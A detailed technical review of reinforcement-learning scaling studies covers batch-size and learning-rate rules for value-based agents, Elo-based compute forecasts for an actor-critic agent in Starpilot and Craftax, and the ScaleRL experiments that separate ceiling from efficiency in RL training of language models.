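The study covers 12 simulated control tasks and three algorithms: soft actor-critic on four OpenAI Gym tasks, BRO (which uses a larger, more heavily regularized network) on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and Parallel Q-Learning on one Isaac Gym task. For the first two benchmarks, Rybkin and colleagues tried several batch sizes and learning rates at ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They looked for the settings that reached a target score with the least data, then fitted two power laws:

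best batch size = β_B × σ^(−α_B)

best learning rate = β_η × σ^(−α_η)

Tasks in the same benchmark share the exponents, but each task has its own β values. On DeepMind Control, the exponents were 0.47 for batch size and 0.26 for learning rate, so doubling the ratio lowers the best batch size by 28% and the best learning rate by 16%. On OpenAI Gym, the exponents were 0.33 and 0.30, so the reductions are 20% and 19%.

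Methods from pretraining offer little help in finding these values. One common method uses the noise in the gradients to estimate a critical batch size, above which larger batches bring diminishing returns. Rybkin and colleagues calculated it for their critics and found little correlation with the best batch size. The best batch size and learning rate also had almost no correlation with each other, which let the researchers fit the two rules separately. The rules do not apply to reinforcement learning in general. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that for an actor-critic agent in two games, the best batch size rises with compute and the best learning rate stays roughly constant.

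### Data and compute for a target score

Most scaling curves show the score that a given amount of compute buys. Rybkin and colleagues instead fix the score and ask how much data the agent needs to reach it:

D(σ) = D_min × (1 + (σ/σ₀)^(−α))

D_min is the number of environment steps the agent needs however many updates it makes. The compute, in arithmetic operations, is

C(σ) = 10 × N × B(σ) × σ × D(σ)

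where N is the number of parameters and B(σ) the best batch size from the rule. The 10 comes from three forward passes through the critic, at about 2 operations per parameter each, and one backward pass, at about 4.

The table below combines the rules for cheetah-run, a DeepMind Control task in which a simulated two-legged cheetah learns to run. The published coefficients for a network of 4.92 million parameters are D_min = 350,000, σ₀ = 0.45 and α = 0.74. The batch sizes and learning rates are the study's predictions, and the last two columns follow from the formulas.

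| Ratio | Batch size | Learning rate | Environment steps | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 784 | 7.5e-4 | 674,000 | 1.30e16 |
| 1 | 560 | 6.3e-4 | 544,000 | 1.50e16 |
| 2 | 400 | 5.2e-4 | 466,000 | 1.83e16 |
| 4 | 288 | 4.4e-4 | 420,000 | 2.38e16 |
| 8 | 208 | 3.7e-4 | 392,000 | 3.21e16 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 8 reduces the data needed by 28% but multiplies compute by 2.1. If the batch size had stayed at 560, compute would have risen 5.8-fold, even assuming that the larger batch did not harm learning. The batch-size rule therefore accounts for much of the shape of this compute curve. Some of the batch sizes are extrapolations, since the largest batch in the DeepMind Control grid was 512.

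The best ratio depends on how much compute an environment step is treated as equivalent to. Rybkin and colleagues combine compute C and data D into one budget, F = C + δ × D, and for DeepMind Control they count each step as 1e10 operations to approximate running time. With that value, the total for cheetah-run is lowest near a ratio of 0.5. The best ratio falls as F^(−0.53), so a budget ten times larger calls for a ratio about 3.4 times lower. Harder targets need larger budgets, so they favour collecting new data over reusing existing data more.

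To test the extrapolation, they left out the two ratios that needed the most data, or the two that needed the most compute, and predicted them from the rest. They also predicted the best ratio at the two largest budgets from smaller budgets. They call the predictions reliable, but each fit has only two held-out points. The networks had between 150,000 and 5 million parameters, far smaller than a language model.

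These curves measure how quickly an agent reaches a target performance and provide very little information about the best performance it can reach. Before fitting, the researchers replace each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls, then record when it first reaches the target, so an agent that reaches the target and later collapses can still count as a success.

### Model size and the best batch

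Rybkin and colleagues kept the size of the network fixed within each benchmark. Several of the same researchers then varied it. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025), they trained BRO on three HumanoidBench tasks and one DeepMind Control task, crossing ratios of 1 to 8 with network widths from 256 to 2,048 (and 128 on one task) and batch sizes from 16 to 4,096. They found that larger models do best with larger batches, and fitted

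best batch size = a / (σ^α × (1 + b × N^(−β)))

For h1-crawl, in which a simulated humanoid robot learns to crawl, a = 1,681, α = 0.30, b = 6.01e7 and β = 1.12. At a ratio of 1, this gives a best batch size of 135 for a million parameters, 899 for 10 million and 1,577 for 100 million. Raising the ratio to 8 divides each batch size by 1.9. The best batch size levels off as models grow because the ratio becomes the main limit on it.

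The formula fits the data loosely, with an average error of 49%. A plain power law in ratio and model size has an average error of 55%, so the evidence that the best batch size levels off is modest. The exponent β is 0.07 on one task and 12.71 on another, h1-stand. For h1-stand, the formula predicts a best batch size of about 0.2 for a model with 340,000 parameters, so it is not suitable for model sizes outside the range used to fit it.

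An error of 49% matters less than it seems to, because many batch sizes work about equally well. On average, the agent needed 18% more data with batches two to four times larger than the predicted best, and 30% more with batches eight to sixteen times larger. It needed 52% more with batches eight to sixteen times smaller. But no single batch size suits every model, since at a ratio of 8, the best batch sizes for the smallest and largest networks differed by a factor of about 40.

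### Overfitting to poor targets

Fu and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing TD errors on the replay buffer with TD errors on held-out data, which came from a second copy of the environment where the same agent acted but never trained on the results. For h1-crawl, larger batches lowered the error on the training data at every model size. On the held-out data, they also lowered the error for the large networks, up to a point, but at widths of 256 and 512 the error stopped falling or rose.

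Fu and colleagues trace the problem to the targets and call it TD-overfitting. Ordinary overfitting, in which the critic memorizes its stored data, should hurt larger networks more, but here they had lower errors on both sets. A small network has to use the same internal features for many different states, so fitting its predictions to some states disturbs its predictions for others. The lagging copy then picks up the disturbed predictions, which become targets. A large batch averages out the noise in each update, which normally helps, but here it moves the critic more accurately towards bad targets.

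They tested this by training a second network, a passive critic, alongside the main critic. The passive critic learns from the main critic's targets but doesn't influence them. If the problem were limited capacity to fit the targets, a wide passive critic should do well even when the main critic is narrow, but it did only slightly better than a narrow one. With targets from a main critic of width 512, a passive critic of width 2,048 had a high held-out error. When the main critic had a width of 2,048, passive critics of width 512 or 1,024 fit its targets quite well.

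This is good evidence that the source of the targets matters more than the capacity of the network that fits them. But a wider main critic also changes how the agent behaves, and therefore what data it collects, so the evidence doesn't completely isolate the effect of target quality.

Other experiments confirm the harm from large batches but raise doubts about whether larger models escape it. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) repeated a batch-size sweep for TD learning and found that larger batches did not help or made performance worse. They also show that bootstrapping can fail badly on a long task. In a maze where every reward is −1 or 0, no correct value can be positive, but in 14 of 15 runs the average predicted value rose above zero, eventually exceeding 900 in magnitude.

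Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, trained agents offline, on a fixed dataset. Two TD-based methods fell to a success rate of 0% on two maze environments when the batch size rose to 4,096 with all other settings unchanged. Park, Yang and colleagues also cite a separate 2026 paper by Park, which reports that a large fixed batch size degrades TD learning across network sizes. Offline learning may differ from online learning here because an agent that never acts cannot discover that its predictions are wrong. Until someone runs the same sweep in both settings, the claim that large models tolerate large batches is best limited to online control tasks like those of Fu and colleagues.

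### When a default learning rate is good enough

Fu and colleagues used a learning rate of 3e-4 throughout their main experiments. In separate sweeps, they found that the best rate fell with model size (correlation −0.75) and with the updates-to-data ratio (−0.46), and rose with batch size (0.42). The link with the ratio agrees with the earlier rule, but the link with batch size did not appear in the earlier study, possibly because that study did not vary model size.

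Despite these correlations, using the default learning rate made very little difference to the data requirement. For each task, they tried five learning rates from 1e-4 to 5e-4 with the combinations of ratio, model size and batch size that their rules recommend. The data requirement at the selected rate differed from that at the default by about 1% on one task and 5% on another, and was the same on the other two.

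The published coefficients for h1-crawl suggest why. If the model grows from 1 million to 10 million parameters at a fixed batch size and a ratio of 1, the best learning rate falls by half. But the batch-size rule also raises the best batch from 135 to 899, and that doubles the best learning rate. The two effects cancel almost exactly. From 10 million to 100 million parameters the best batch size grows much less, and the predicted learning rate falls by 40%. (The learning-rate formula has an average error of 37.5%, so this is only a rough calculation.)

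The default is therefore safe over the range that Fu and colleagues tested, but they had chosen a good one. In their grid search, a rate 1.5 to 2 times the best one raised the data requirement by 18%, and a rate between half and two thirds of the best raised it by 35%. Someone who starts with a worse default, or moves to a much larger model, should expect the data requirement to rise by more than 5%.

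### Curves fitted with fixed settings

Researchers usually tune an agent at one updates-to-data ratio and reuse the settings at others. Rybkin and colleagues compared this practice with their fitted rules on OpenAI Gym. Agents with reused settings needed more data at the other ratios than agents that followed the rules, especially at high ratios. The paper's main text gives the tuning ratio as 2, but its appendix gives it as 1.

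Such a penalty makes extra updates look less useful than they are. The table's middle column gives the data requirement from the published Gym curve, as a multiple of D_min. The right-hand column adds invented penalties of 10%, 20% and 40% at ratios of 4, 8 and 16.

| Ratio | Data needed, tuned settings | Data needed, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
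| 16 | 1.39 | 1.94 |

With fixed settings, the curve appears to have reached its floor by a ratio of 8. Fitting the same formula to that column gives a floor of about 1.9, although the true floor is 1. The invented penalties are realistic in size. Under the Gym rules, the batch size and learning rate tuned at a ratio of 1 are both more than twice as high as they should be at a ratio of 16, and Fu and colleagues measured penalties of 18% and 27% for two- to fourfold errors in each.

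Fu and colleagues extended their study to 13 more DeepMind Control tasks by reusing runs from the 2024 study that introduced BRO, all of which had a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 3e-4. On some tasks, performance got worse as the updates-to-data ratio or the model size increased. The formula for the data requirement, which had one term for the ratio and one for model size, could not describe this decline. Fits to individual tasks became unstable and the exponents went towards zero, which would mean that neither more updates nor a larger model helps. To get usable curves, the researchers had to share exponents across tasks or average the tasks. This reduces the noise in the fit, but the underlying runs still have the wrong batch size.

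In another of their experiments, though, keeping the batch size fixed increased the data the agents needed by only 3% on average. They kept the batch size that suited the smallest budget and increased compute as their rules recommend, raising the ratio and model size together. The increase was small probably partly because a higher ratio lowers the best batch size while a larger model raises it, so the best value changes less than when only one of them grows. Spending all the extra compute on model size raised the data requirement by 11%, and spending it all on updates raised it by 26%.

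These differences are about as large as the errors in the fitted curve. Fu and colleagues' formula missed the measured data requirement by an average of 10% for the combinations used in the fit, 15% for combinations between them, and 18% for ratios or widths one doubling beyond them. The formula is accurate enough to show that putting everything into extra updates is wasteful, but an 11% advantage at the next scale up is smaller than its typical error.

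The recommended mix of ratio and model size is even less certain. On h1-crawl, the best ratio and model size for a given budget remained unpredictable even with more than 50 random seeds per combination. The compute needed was much easier to predict, since many combinations perform about equally well.

Fixed settings can also change the score an agent reaches within a given number of updates. Park and colleagues tested their own method, which replaces TD targets with a set of constraints on the predicted values, on a large maze with batch sizes up to 8,192. With settings chosen at a batch size of 256, the success rate rose from 64.6% at 256 to 70.8% at 2,048, then dropped to 59.5% at 8,192. They then retuned the strength of the penalty for breaking a constraint and how closely the agent imitates the dataset, separately for each batch size. This raised the success rate at 8,192 to 77.4%, so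 most of the apparent harm from very large batches had come from using settings chosen for small ones.

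## Hyperparameter rules for an actor-critic agent in two games

The batch-size rule for value-based agents depends on how often they reuse stored data, so agents that use each observation only once need a different rule. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zeyu Zheng and three colleagues at Google DeepMind first fit rules for batch size and learning rate on small training budgets, then use those rules to measure the best model size for each budget.

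### The agent and the games

The agent is A2C (advantage actor-critic), a network with two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts future reward. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the update makes it more probable. (GRPO uses the group average in place of a critic.) A2C also has an entropy bonus, which keeps the action probabilities spread out. In a preliminary search, the best bonus strength did not change with compute, so Zheng and colleagues used one fixed value per game.

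Starpilot is a scrolling shooter that gives 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Craftax is a survival game with nine floors. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues built it to test exploration and long-term planning (*Craftax*, 2024). The player earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time it reaches each achievement in an episode, up to 226 in total. Both games generate new levels at random.

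### Fitting the rules on small budgets

The first stage covers seven budgets from 1e14 to 1e17 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). At each budget, Zheng and colleagues tested every combination of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four model sizes, 196 in all. Neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of 1.4 and neighbouring batch sizes by a factor of 2. With five random seeds per combination, the search at 1e17 FLOPs alone takes 980 runs, which together use nearly ten times the compute of a single run at 1e19 FLOPs.

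Returns vary a lot between seeds, so the winner of such a search depends partly on luck. The researchers resampled the seeds 1,000 times at each budget. For each resample, they recorded the batch size and learning rate with the highest interquartile mean return, which is the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters. They then fitted power laws to all 1,000 winners. A setting that wins only because of one lucky seed loses in the many resamples that omit that seed, so it has less influence on the fit.

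To test the rules, they fitted them on budgets up to 1e16 and predicted the settings for 1e17. In Starpilot, the predicted settings earned a mean return of 32.02, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the search. In Craftax, the predicted settings earned 63.46, compared with 64.76. The real shortfalls are probably smaller than the measured 1% and 2%, because the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

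They then refitted the rules with the 1e17 results included. These are the exponents of compute in the final fits, along with the ones for model size from the second stage:

| Quantity | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch size | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Best learning rate | −0.023 | −0.082 |
| Best model size | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Ten times the compute therefore calls for a batch about 2.5 times larger in Starpilot and 1.8 times larger in Craftax.

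### A learning-rate exponent with an uncertain sign

The paper gives two exponents for the Craftax learning rate that seem to conflict because they come from different fits. The small positive exponent in the text comes from the test fit, which used budgets from 3e14 to 1e16. The table of fitted values lists −0.082, from a refit that added budgets of 3e16 and 1e17. The later experiments used the negative exponent, with learning rates falling from about 8.7e-4 at 1e15 to 4.9e-4 at 1e19.

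If another factor of ten in compute can flip the sign of an exponent, we can't distinguish it from zero with these data. Between 3e14 and 1e17, an exponent of −0.082 lowers the learning rate by 38%, which is only about 1.4 steps on the grid. The batch size in Starpilot changes by almost four steps over its range, so the direction of that rule is much more certain. Both refitted learning-rate exponents are negative, so I see little conflict with the common view that the rate should fall as compute grows, although Zheng and colleagues say their trend contradicts it.

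The uncertainty does little harm over the range they used. Suppose, for illustration, the true exponent were +0.05. Going from 1e17 to 1e19 would then raise the best rate by 26%, while the fitted rule would lower its predicted rate by 31%. The two rates would differ by a factor of 1.8, or less than two grid steps. Over a millionfold increase they would differ by a factor of six, which could easily ruin a run. The close match at 1e17 is good evidence that the rules find settings that work, but it is only weak evidence for the exponents, because several neighbouring settings do about equally well.

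### Why mean return extrapolates badly

Game designers' decisions about points affect the obvious measure of an agent, its mean return, which is the average number of points per episode. In early versions of Craftax, every achievement was worth 1 point, and agents that died soon after entering the dungeon learned to stay out of it. Matthews and colleagues raised the reward for harder achievements to correct this. Different weights would have changed the shape of the return curve.

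*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) describes a similar problem in Starpilot. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a return of 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. Its return can therefore rise sharply while its skill improves steadily.

Zheng and colleagues fitted mean return as a linear function of log compute. In Starpilot, the line matched the returns at the budgets used in the fit but extrapolated poorly to 1e18. In Craftax, it did not match the returns even at the budgets used in the fit.

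### An Elo score for a one-player game

Elo ratings come from chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a game:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Earlier studies of board games had found that Elo grows predictably with training compute. A one-player game has no opponents, so Zheng and colleagues compared agents by their returns on the same 1,024 held-out levels. They put the final agent from every training run into a league, together with one that acts at random. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won that level, and equal returns counted as half a win each.

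If agent X does better than agent Y on 600 levels, ties on 100 and does worse on 324, its win rate is 650/1,024, or 63%, counting each tie as half a win. That corresponds to a gap of 96 Elo points. With many agents, the pairwise gaps will not be exactly consistent, so the researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a single rating chosen to best fit all the win rates. They then shift the ratings so that the random agent's is zero.

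The best agent's fitted Elo rises by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the best agent should beat the best agent with a tenth of the compute on about four out of five levels.

Elo extrapolated much better than mean return in both games. But a straight line is a weak choice for a score with a maximum, and the paper reports no comparison with the saturating curves that language-model researchers fit to pass rates. Elo also ignores the size of each win, so an agent that scores one point more than its rival on every level gets the same result as one that scores fifty more. The Elo line cannot continue forever in Craftax, because two agents that both earned all 226 points would tie on every level, whatever their compute.

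### Intrinsic performance, an earlier answer

Hilton and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had dealt with uneven returns by measuring performance in compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the minimum compute needed to reach the same return with any model in the same family. If the minimum compute for a return of 15 in Starpilot is 1e15 FLOPs, every agent with a return of 15 has an intrinsic performance of 1e15, including a badly sized model that needed five times as much.

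With this measure, the uneven learning curves became regular enough to fit

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters and E the number of environment steps. The other symbols are constants, some of them fitted. The best model size then grows as compute to the power 1 / (1 + α_N/α_E). For Starpilot this came to 0.65 in the game's easy mode and 0.54 in its hard mode.

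The formula is useful for dividing compute between model size and data, and it can predict how quickly an untested model would learn. For example, an infinitely wide network should reach the final performance of the largest Starpilot model in about half as many steps. The formula cannot forecast a return that no agent has yet reached, because converting an intrinsic performance of 1e20 into points requires already knowing the return an agent can reach with 1e20 FLOPs.

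Hilton and colleagues found other smooth measures in some games. In the two-player game Dota 2, they used TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, and suspected it was approaching a maximum. Fitting two plausible formulas to the same data gave maximums of 35 and 54, so they had little confidence in either estimate.

### Finding the best model size

In the second stage, Zheng and colleagues trained networks of several widths at each budget from 1e15 to 1e18 FLOPs, with ten seeds per width. Total compute is the compute per frame of play multiplied by the number of frames, so at a fixed budget a larger model trains on fewer frames. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to Elo against the logarithm of model size and took its peak as the best size. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes for budgets up to 1e17 FLOPs. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 2.7 times as large and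 trains on about 3.7 times as many frames.

All the models at one budget shared the batch size and learning rate from the first-stage rules, which could distort the parabola if wide and narrow models need different settings. Hilton and colleagues made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of width. The Starpilot widths at 1e18 run from 16 to 40, so their rule would vary the learning rate by a factor of 1.6 across the sweep, little more than one step on the first-stage grid. Any distortion from the learning rate is probably small.

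At 1e18, the predicted model size in Starpilot was 31% above the measured best, but a model of that size scored only 8 Elo points below the best. In Craftax, the predicted size was within 3% of the measured best, yet that model scored 25 points below it. Such a small difference in size is unlikely to explain that gap, so 25 points is a fair indication of the noise.

The exponent of 0.44 for Starpilot is well below the earlier 0.54 and 0.65. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the newer rule makes the model 8 times larger, while the older ones make it 12 and 20 times larger. The studies used different algorithms and training schedules, and either may explain the difference. Hilton and colleagues took snapshots from single long runs, and they warn that their exponents are uncertain because each budget may need its own learning-rate schedule. Zheng and colleagues trained separately for each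 budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

### The run at 1e19 FLOPs

Finally, the DeepMind researchers trained one configuration per game at 1e19 FLOPs, a hundred times the largest budget used to fit the rules. They took the model size, batch size and learning rate from those rules.

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast Elo at 1e18 | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best measured Elo at 1e18 | 1,111 | 2,088 |
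| Forecast Elo at 1e19 | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Measured Elo at 1e19 | 1,312 | 2,186 |

Both agents fell about 80 Elo points short of their forecast ratings. An agent with the forecast rating would have won 61% of the levels against the real one, so the forecast was useful but optimistic. The shortfall in Craftax is more worrying than the 80-point gap suggests, because the 1e18 result there was above the line. The last tenfold increase in compute added about 100 points in Craftax, less than half of the 224 that the rule implies. In Starpilot it added about 200 of the implied 241.

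The Craftax curve may be starting to flatten because the agent is reaching a limit. Or the hyperparameter rules may have given poor settings at 1e19, in which case a better-tuned run would have stayed closer to the line. Nobody searched for the best settings at that scale, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Even so, the Craftax agent averaged 54.0% of the maximum reward. Zheng and colleagues give the previous best as 20.6%, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) puts it at 18%. The new agent trained on 135 billion frames and the previous best agent on 4 billion, so the new agent is no more efficient with data.

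More frames do not guarantee a better agent, though. Matthews and colleagues trained their strongest agent for 10 billion frames instead of 1 billion and saw hardly any improvement. The plateau may have come from their recipe rather than from a limit of this kind of agent in Craftax. They had tuned the recipe one setting at a time, with one seed, at 1 billion frames. It differed from DeepMind's in algorithm, network and several hyperparameters, including a lower discount factor (0.99 instead of 0.999), which makes distant rewards count for much less. Any of these differences could have limited the agent's performance, and no experiment isolates their effects.

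### A smaller model that overtakes a larger one

In Craftax, the best model size does not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues compared two models and found that the larger one did better at 1e14 FLOPs, the smaller one at 3e14, and the larger one again at 1e15, so they left the 1e14 budget out of the Craftax fits.

Their explanation is that an agent that swaps one skill for another can reuse the same part of its network. It therefore gains little from a larger network, while a smaller one can be trained on more frames for the same compute. On most floors the player must defeat eight enemies before going down to the next, but the way from the first floor to the dungeon is always open. Fighting is easier to learn than finding that entrance, which is surrounded by stone, so the agents learned to fight first. At around 3e14 FLOPs they began to enter the dungeon and largely stopped fighting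 on the way.

The researchers connect this to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes as a cause of plateaus in reinforcement learning. It occurs when skills that share a network interfere with each other and the agent's current behaviour determines what data it gets, so a skill it rarely uses produces little to learn from. In the paper's simplest example, an agent faces two situations with a different correct action in each. If J₁ and J₂ are its chances of choosing correctly, and p = J₁(1 − J₁) and q = J₂(1 − J₂), then J₁ changes at a rate of 2p² − pq and J₂ at 2q² − pq. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, the rates are −0.006 and +0.10. The weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves, and it recovers only once the stronger one is nearly complete. Supervised learning in the same example has no plateau, even though the interference remains.

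Ray interference is a plausible but untested explanation for the Craftax result. Schaul and colleagues propose checking for it by training a separate network for each skill on the same data, or by breaking the link between the agent's behaviour and its data. The DeepMind study reports neither experiment. A simpler explanation is that agents may skip zombies to earn more points elsewhere, without any conflict inside their networks. Defeating a zombie earns 1 point, while entering the dungeon earns 3 and gives access to more. Matthews and colleagues had already noticed that stronger agents defeat fewer zombies, which live only on the first floor, and they saw this as a trade-off.

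Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not hold across all reinforcement-learning environments, and that another algorithm might scale differently even in Craftax. One reversal between two model sizes in one game is weak evidence for such a broad doubt, but it does show how much a fit can depend on the budgets it includes. A team that could train with only 1e14 and 3e14 FLOPs would have concluded that the best model size shrinks as compute grows. Craftax has seven more floors below the dungeon, each with new enemies and skills, so similar reversals could occur at budgets where nobody has compared model sizes.

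## The ScaleRL experiments on ceilings and efficiency

When the Craftax agent fell short of its forecast at 1e19 FLOPs, it was unclear from the data whether the agent was nearing a limit or training with poor settings. Khatri and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in experiments on language models. They changed a reinforcement-learning recipe one choice at a time, fitted the S-shaped saturating curve to each run, and checked whether the choice had moved the ceiling A or only the efficiency parameters B and C_mid. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

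### The set-up and the three stages

Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. It had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, so it could write long solutions from the start. Reinforcement learning then used Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held out 1,000 of them at random, and every 100 updates the model attempted each of these problems 16 times. The average pass rate from each evaluation is one point on the curve.

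Each update used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts. A correct rollout earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and there was no KL penalty. After a short warmup the learning rate stayed at 5e-7. Khatri and colleagues report no search over learning rates, so a loss function that works best at another rate was at a disadvantage. (Fixed learning rates also produced the false rankings of LoRA variants.)

The researchers first tested single changes to a GRPO-style starting recipe in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained the stable variants for longer. They then did leave-one-out runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, each reversing one choice in the finished ScaleRL recipe. Finally, they tested ScaleRL in larger settings, including a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

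These run lengths affect how far each ceiling can be trusted. With the published coefficients for ScaleRL (C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92), the model has made 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. A ceiling estimated from the first-stage runs is therefore largely an extrapolation, while one estimated from the leave-one-out runs is close to the performance the researchers observed.

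For the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the remaining 50,000. This is an impressive demonstration of stability, but the forecast was fairly easy because the fitted curve had already covered 93% of the gain by the halfway point and reached 98% by the end.

### Generating and training at the same time

In a run on 80 GPUs, 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. PPO-off-policy-8, the usual way to coordinate them, alternates between the two jobs. The generators produce rollouts for 384 prompts, and the trainers then make eight updates on 48 prompts each. By the eighth update, the rollouts come from a model seven updates old, and some GPUs have sat idle waiting for the slowest rollouts to finish.

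PipelineRL removes the alternation between generation and training. Generators produce rollouts continuously, and trainers send them new weights after every update. A half-finished rollout continues with the new weights, although the stored intermediate results for its earlier tokens still come from the old ones. Trainers pause only if they get eight updates ahead of the generators, and a limit of four worked equally well.

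PipelineRL reached a similar ceiling with a much higher B. Part of this gain comes from reducing idle GPU time, which counts toward the GPU-hours on the horizontal axis. Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a newsletter commentary on the study, puts the throughput gain from such streaming methods at more than fourfold over standard implementations. PipelineRL's advantage would be smaller if the curve were plotted against the number of updates.

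Khatri and colleagues contradict themselves, though, about whether the asynchronous scheme changes the ceiling. Their abstract lists it among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, while an appendix describes it as one of the few that shift the ceiling, because fresher rollouts keep training closer to the current model. The leave-one-out results support the abstract. Reverting ScaleRL to PPO-off-policy-8 changed its ceiling by no more than 0.02, the study's margin of error.

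### Three loss functions

The starting recipe used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping threshold. At a threshold of 0.26, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 26%. For a rare token, that is a tiny absolute change, such as from 0.001 to 0.00126.

CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax developed, keeps such tokens in the update. It multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

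min(ρ, ε_max) × advantage

where ρ is the same probability ratio as in GRPO. With ε_max = 5, a token whose probability has tripled gets a weight of 3, and one whose probability has risen eightfold gets 5. With DAPO, both would get zero if the advantage is positive.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, calculates one ratio for each rollout, so clipping keeps or drops all of the rollout's tokens together.

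When Khatri and colleagues changed only the loss, GSPO and CISPO both reached much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training, so the team chose it for ScaleRL.

### Precision at the output layer

Generators and trainers run different software, and small rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio ρ is the trainer's probability divided by the generator's, so it can differ from 1 even when both use identical weights.

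The output layer is sensitive to such errors because it produces a score for every possible next token, and the model exponentiates these scores to get probabilities. In the common 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring numbers around 20 are 0.125 apart. If the two programs round an unlikely token's score to neighbouring values, their probabilities for that token differ by 13%, which is half of DAPO's 26% allowance. In 32-bit precision, the spacing is about two millionths.

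Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 but did not improve efficiency. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same fix when they trained models of 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and also applied it to the exponentials inside the attention layers. They report that it removed spikes in the loss, but they did not fit ceilings.

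### Averaging, normalization and prompts without a signal

An update combines rollouts of very different lengths. Suppose the model answers a prompt once in 1,000 tokens and once in 9,000. GRPO averages within each rollout first, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer. Averaging by prompt gives all 10,000 tokens equal weight within the prompt, and every prompt equal weight in the batch. Averaging by token gives every token in the batch equal weight, so prompts with long answers count for more.

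Khatri and colleagues got the highest ceiling by averaging within prompts. The best method probably depends on whether a model's answers are too short or too long. Tang and colleagues began with a sum over all tokens, to encourage a pretrained model to reason at length. They later switched to averaging within rollouts to keep the answers from getting even longer.

The choice of advantage normalization made little difference. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the only correct rollout in a group of 16 counts 3.87 times as much as a correct rollout in an evenly split group. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or not dividing at all, lowers that ratio to 1.875. These two options differ only in the overall size of the update, which the optimizer largely evens out, so they should give similar results. ScaleRL divides by the batch standard deviation.

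A prompt gives no training signal when all its rollouts score the same, but the starting recipe still counts it when averaging the update. If 12 of the 48 prompts are like this, dividing by 48 makes the average update a quarter smaller than dividing by the other 36. Leaving such prompts out of the average, which the researchers call zero-variance filtering, gave a higher ceiling. The filtering does not save the compute used to generate the rollouts.

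### Dropping easy prompts

Training repeats the same problems many times, and the model eventually solves some of them almost every time. ScaleRL tracks each problem's pass rate and permanently removes the problem once the rate reaches 90%, so later batches contain more problems that the model can still learn from. This is a simple curriculum, meaning a rule about which problems the model sees and when.

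In the single-change comparison, Khatri and colleagues report that dropping easy prompts raised the ceiling. This conflicts with their abstract, which says that the curriculum mainly changes efficiency. They kept that sentence in the version published at ICLR 2026, and their conference slides also list the curriculum under training efficiency.

The leave-one-out runs could have resolved this, but their caption lists seven reversed choices, and restoring the easy prompts is not one of them. That leaves only one direct comparison in the paper, and it contradicts the abstract.

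The abstract may still be right, because a curriculum that only sped up learning in the later part of a short run could easily look like one that raised the ceiling. Between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours, curves with ceilings of 0.61 and 0.66 can stay within 0.005 of each other if both start from a pass rate of 0.30. This is a reason to doubt the measured ceiling, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling stayed the same. The obvious test would be a run of 16,000 GPU-hours with the easy prompts left in.

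### Removing one choice from the full recipe

The same disagreement between short and long runs appears for the loss function and the precision fix, the two choices with the largest measured effects. In the table, "within 0.02" means the ceiling differed from the full recipe's by no more than the margin of error.

| Choice in ScaleRL | Ceiling when added to the starting recipe | Ceiling when removed from ScaleRL |
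|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL | Similar | Within 0.02 |
| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher | Within 0.02 |
| 32-bit output layer | 0.61 instead of 0.52 | Within 0.02 |
| Averaging within prompts | Higher | Within 0.02 |
| Batch-level normalization | Similar | Within 0.02 |
| Zero-variance filtering | Higher | Within 0.02 |
| Dropping easy prompts | Higher | No run named |

The researchers also replaced ScaleRL's way of limiting answer length. ScaleRL interrupts an overlong answer with an instruction to stop thinking and write the solution. The replacement reduces the reward for correct answers that run too long, and it did not improve performance either.

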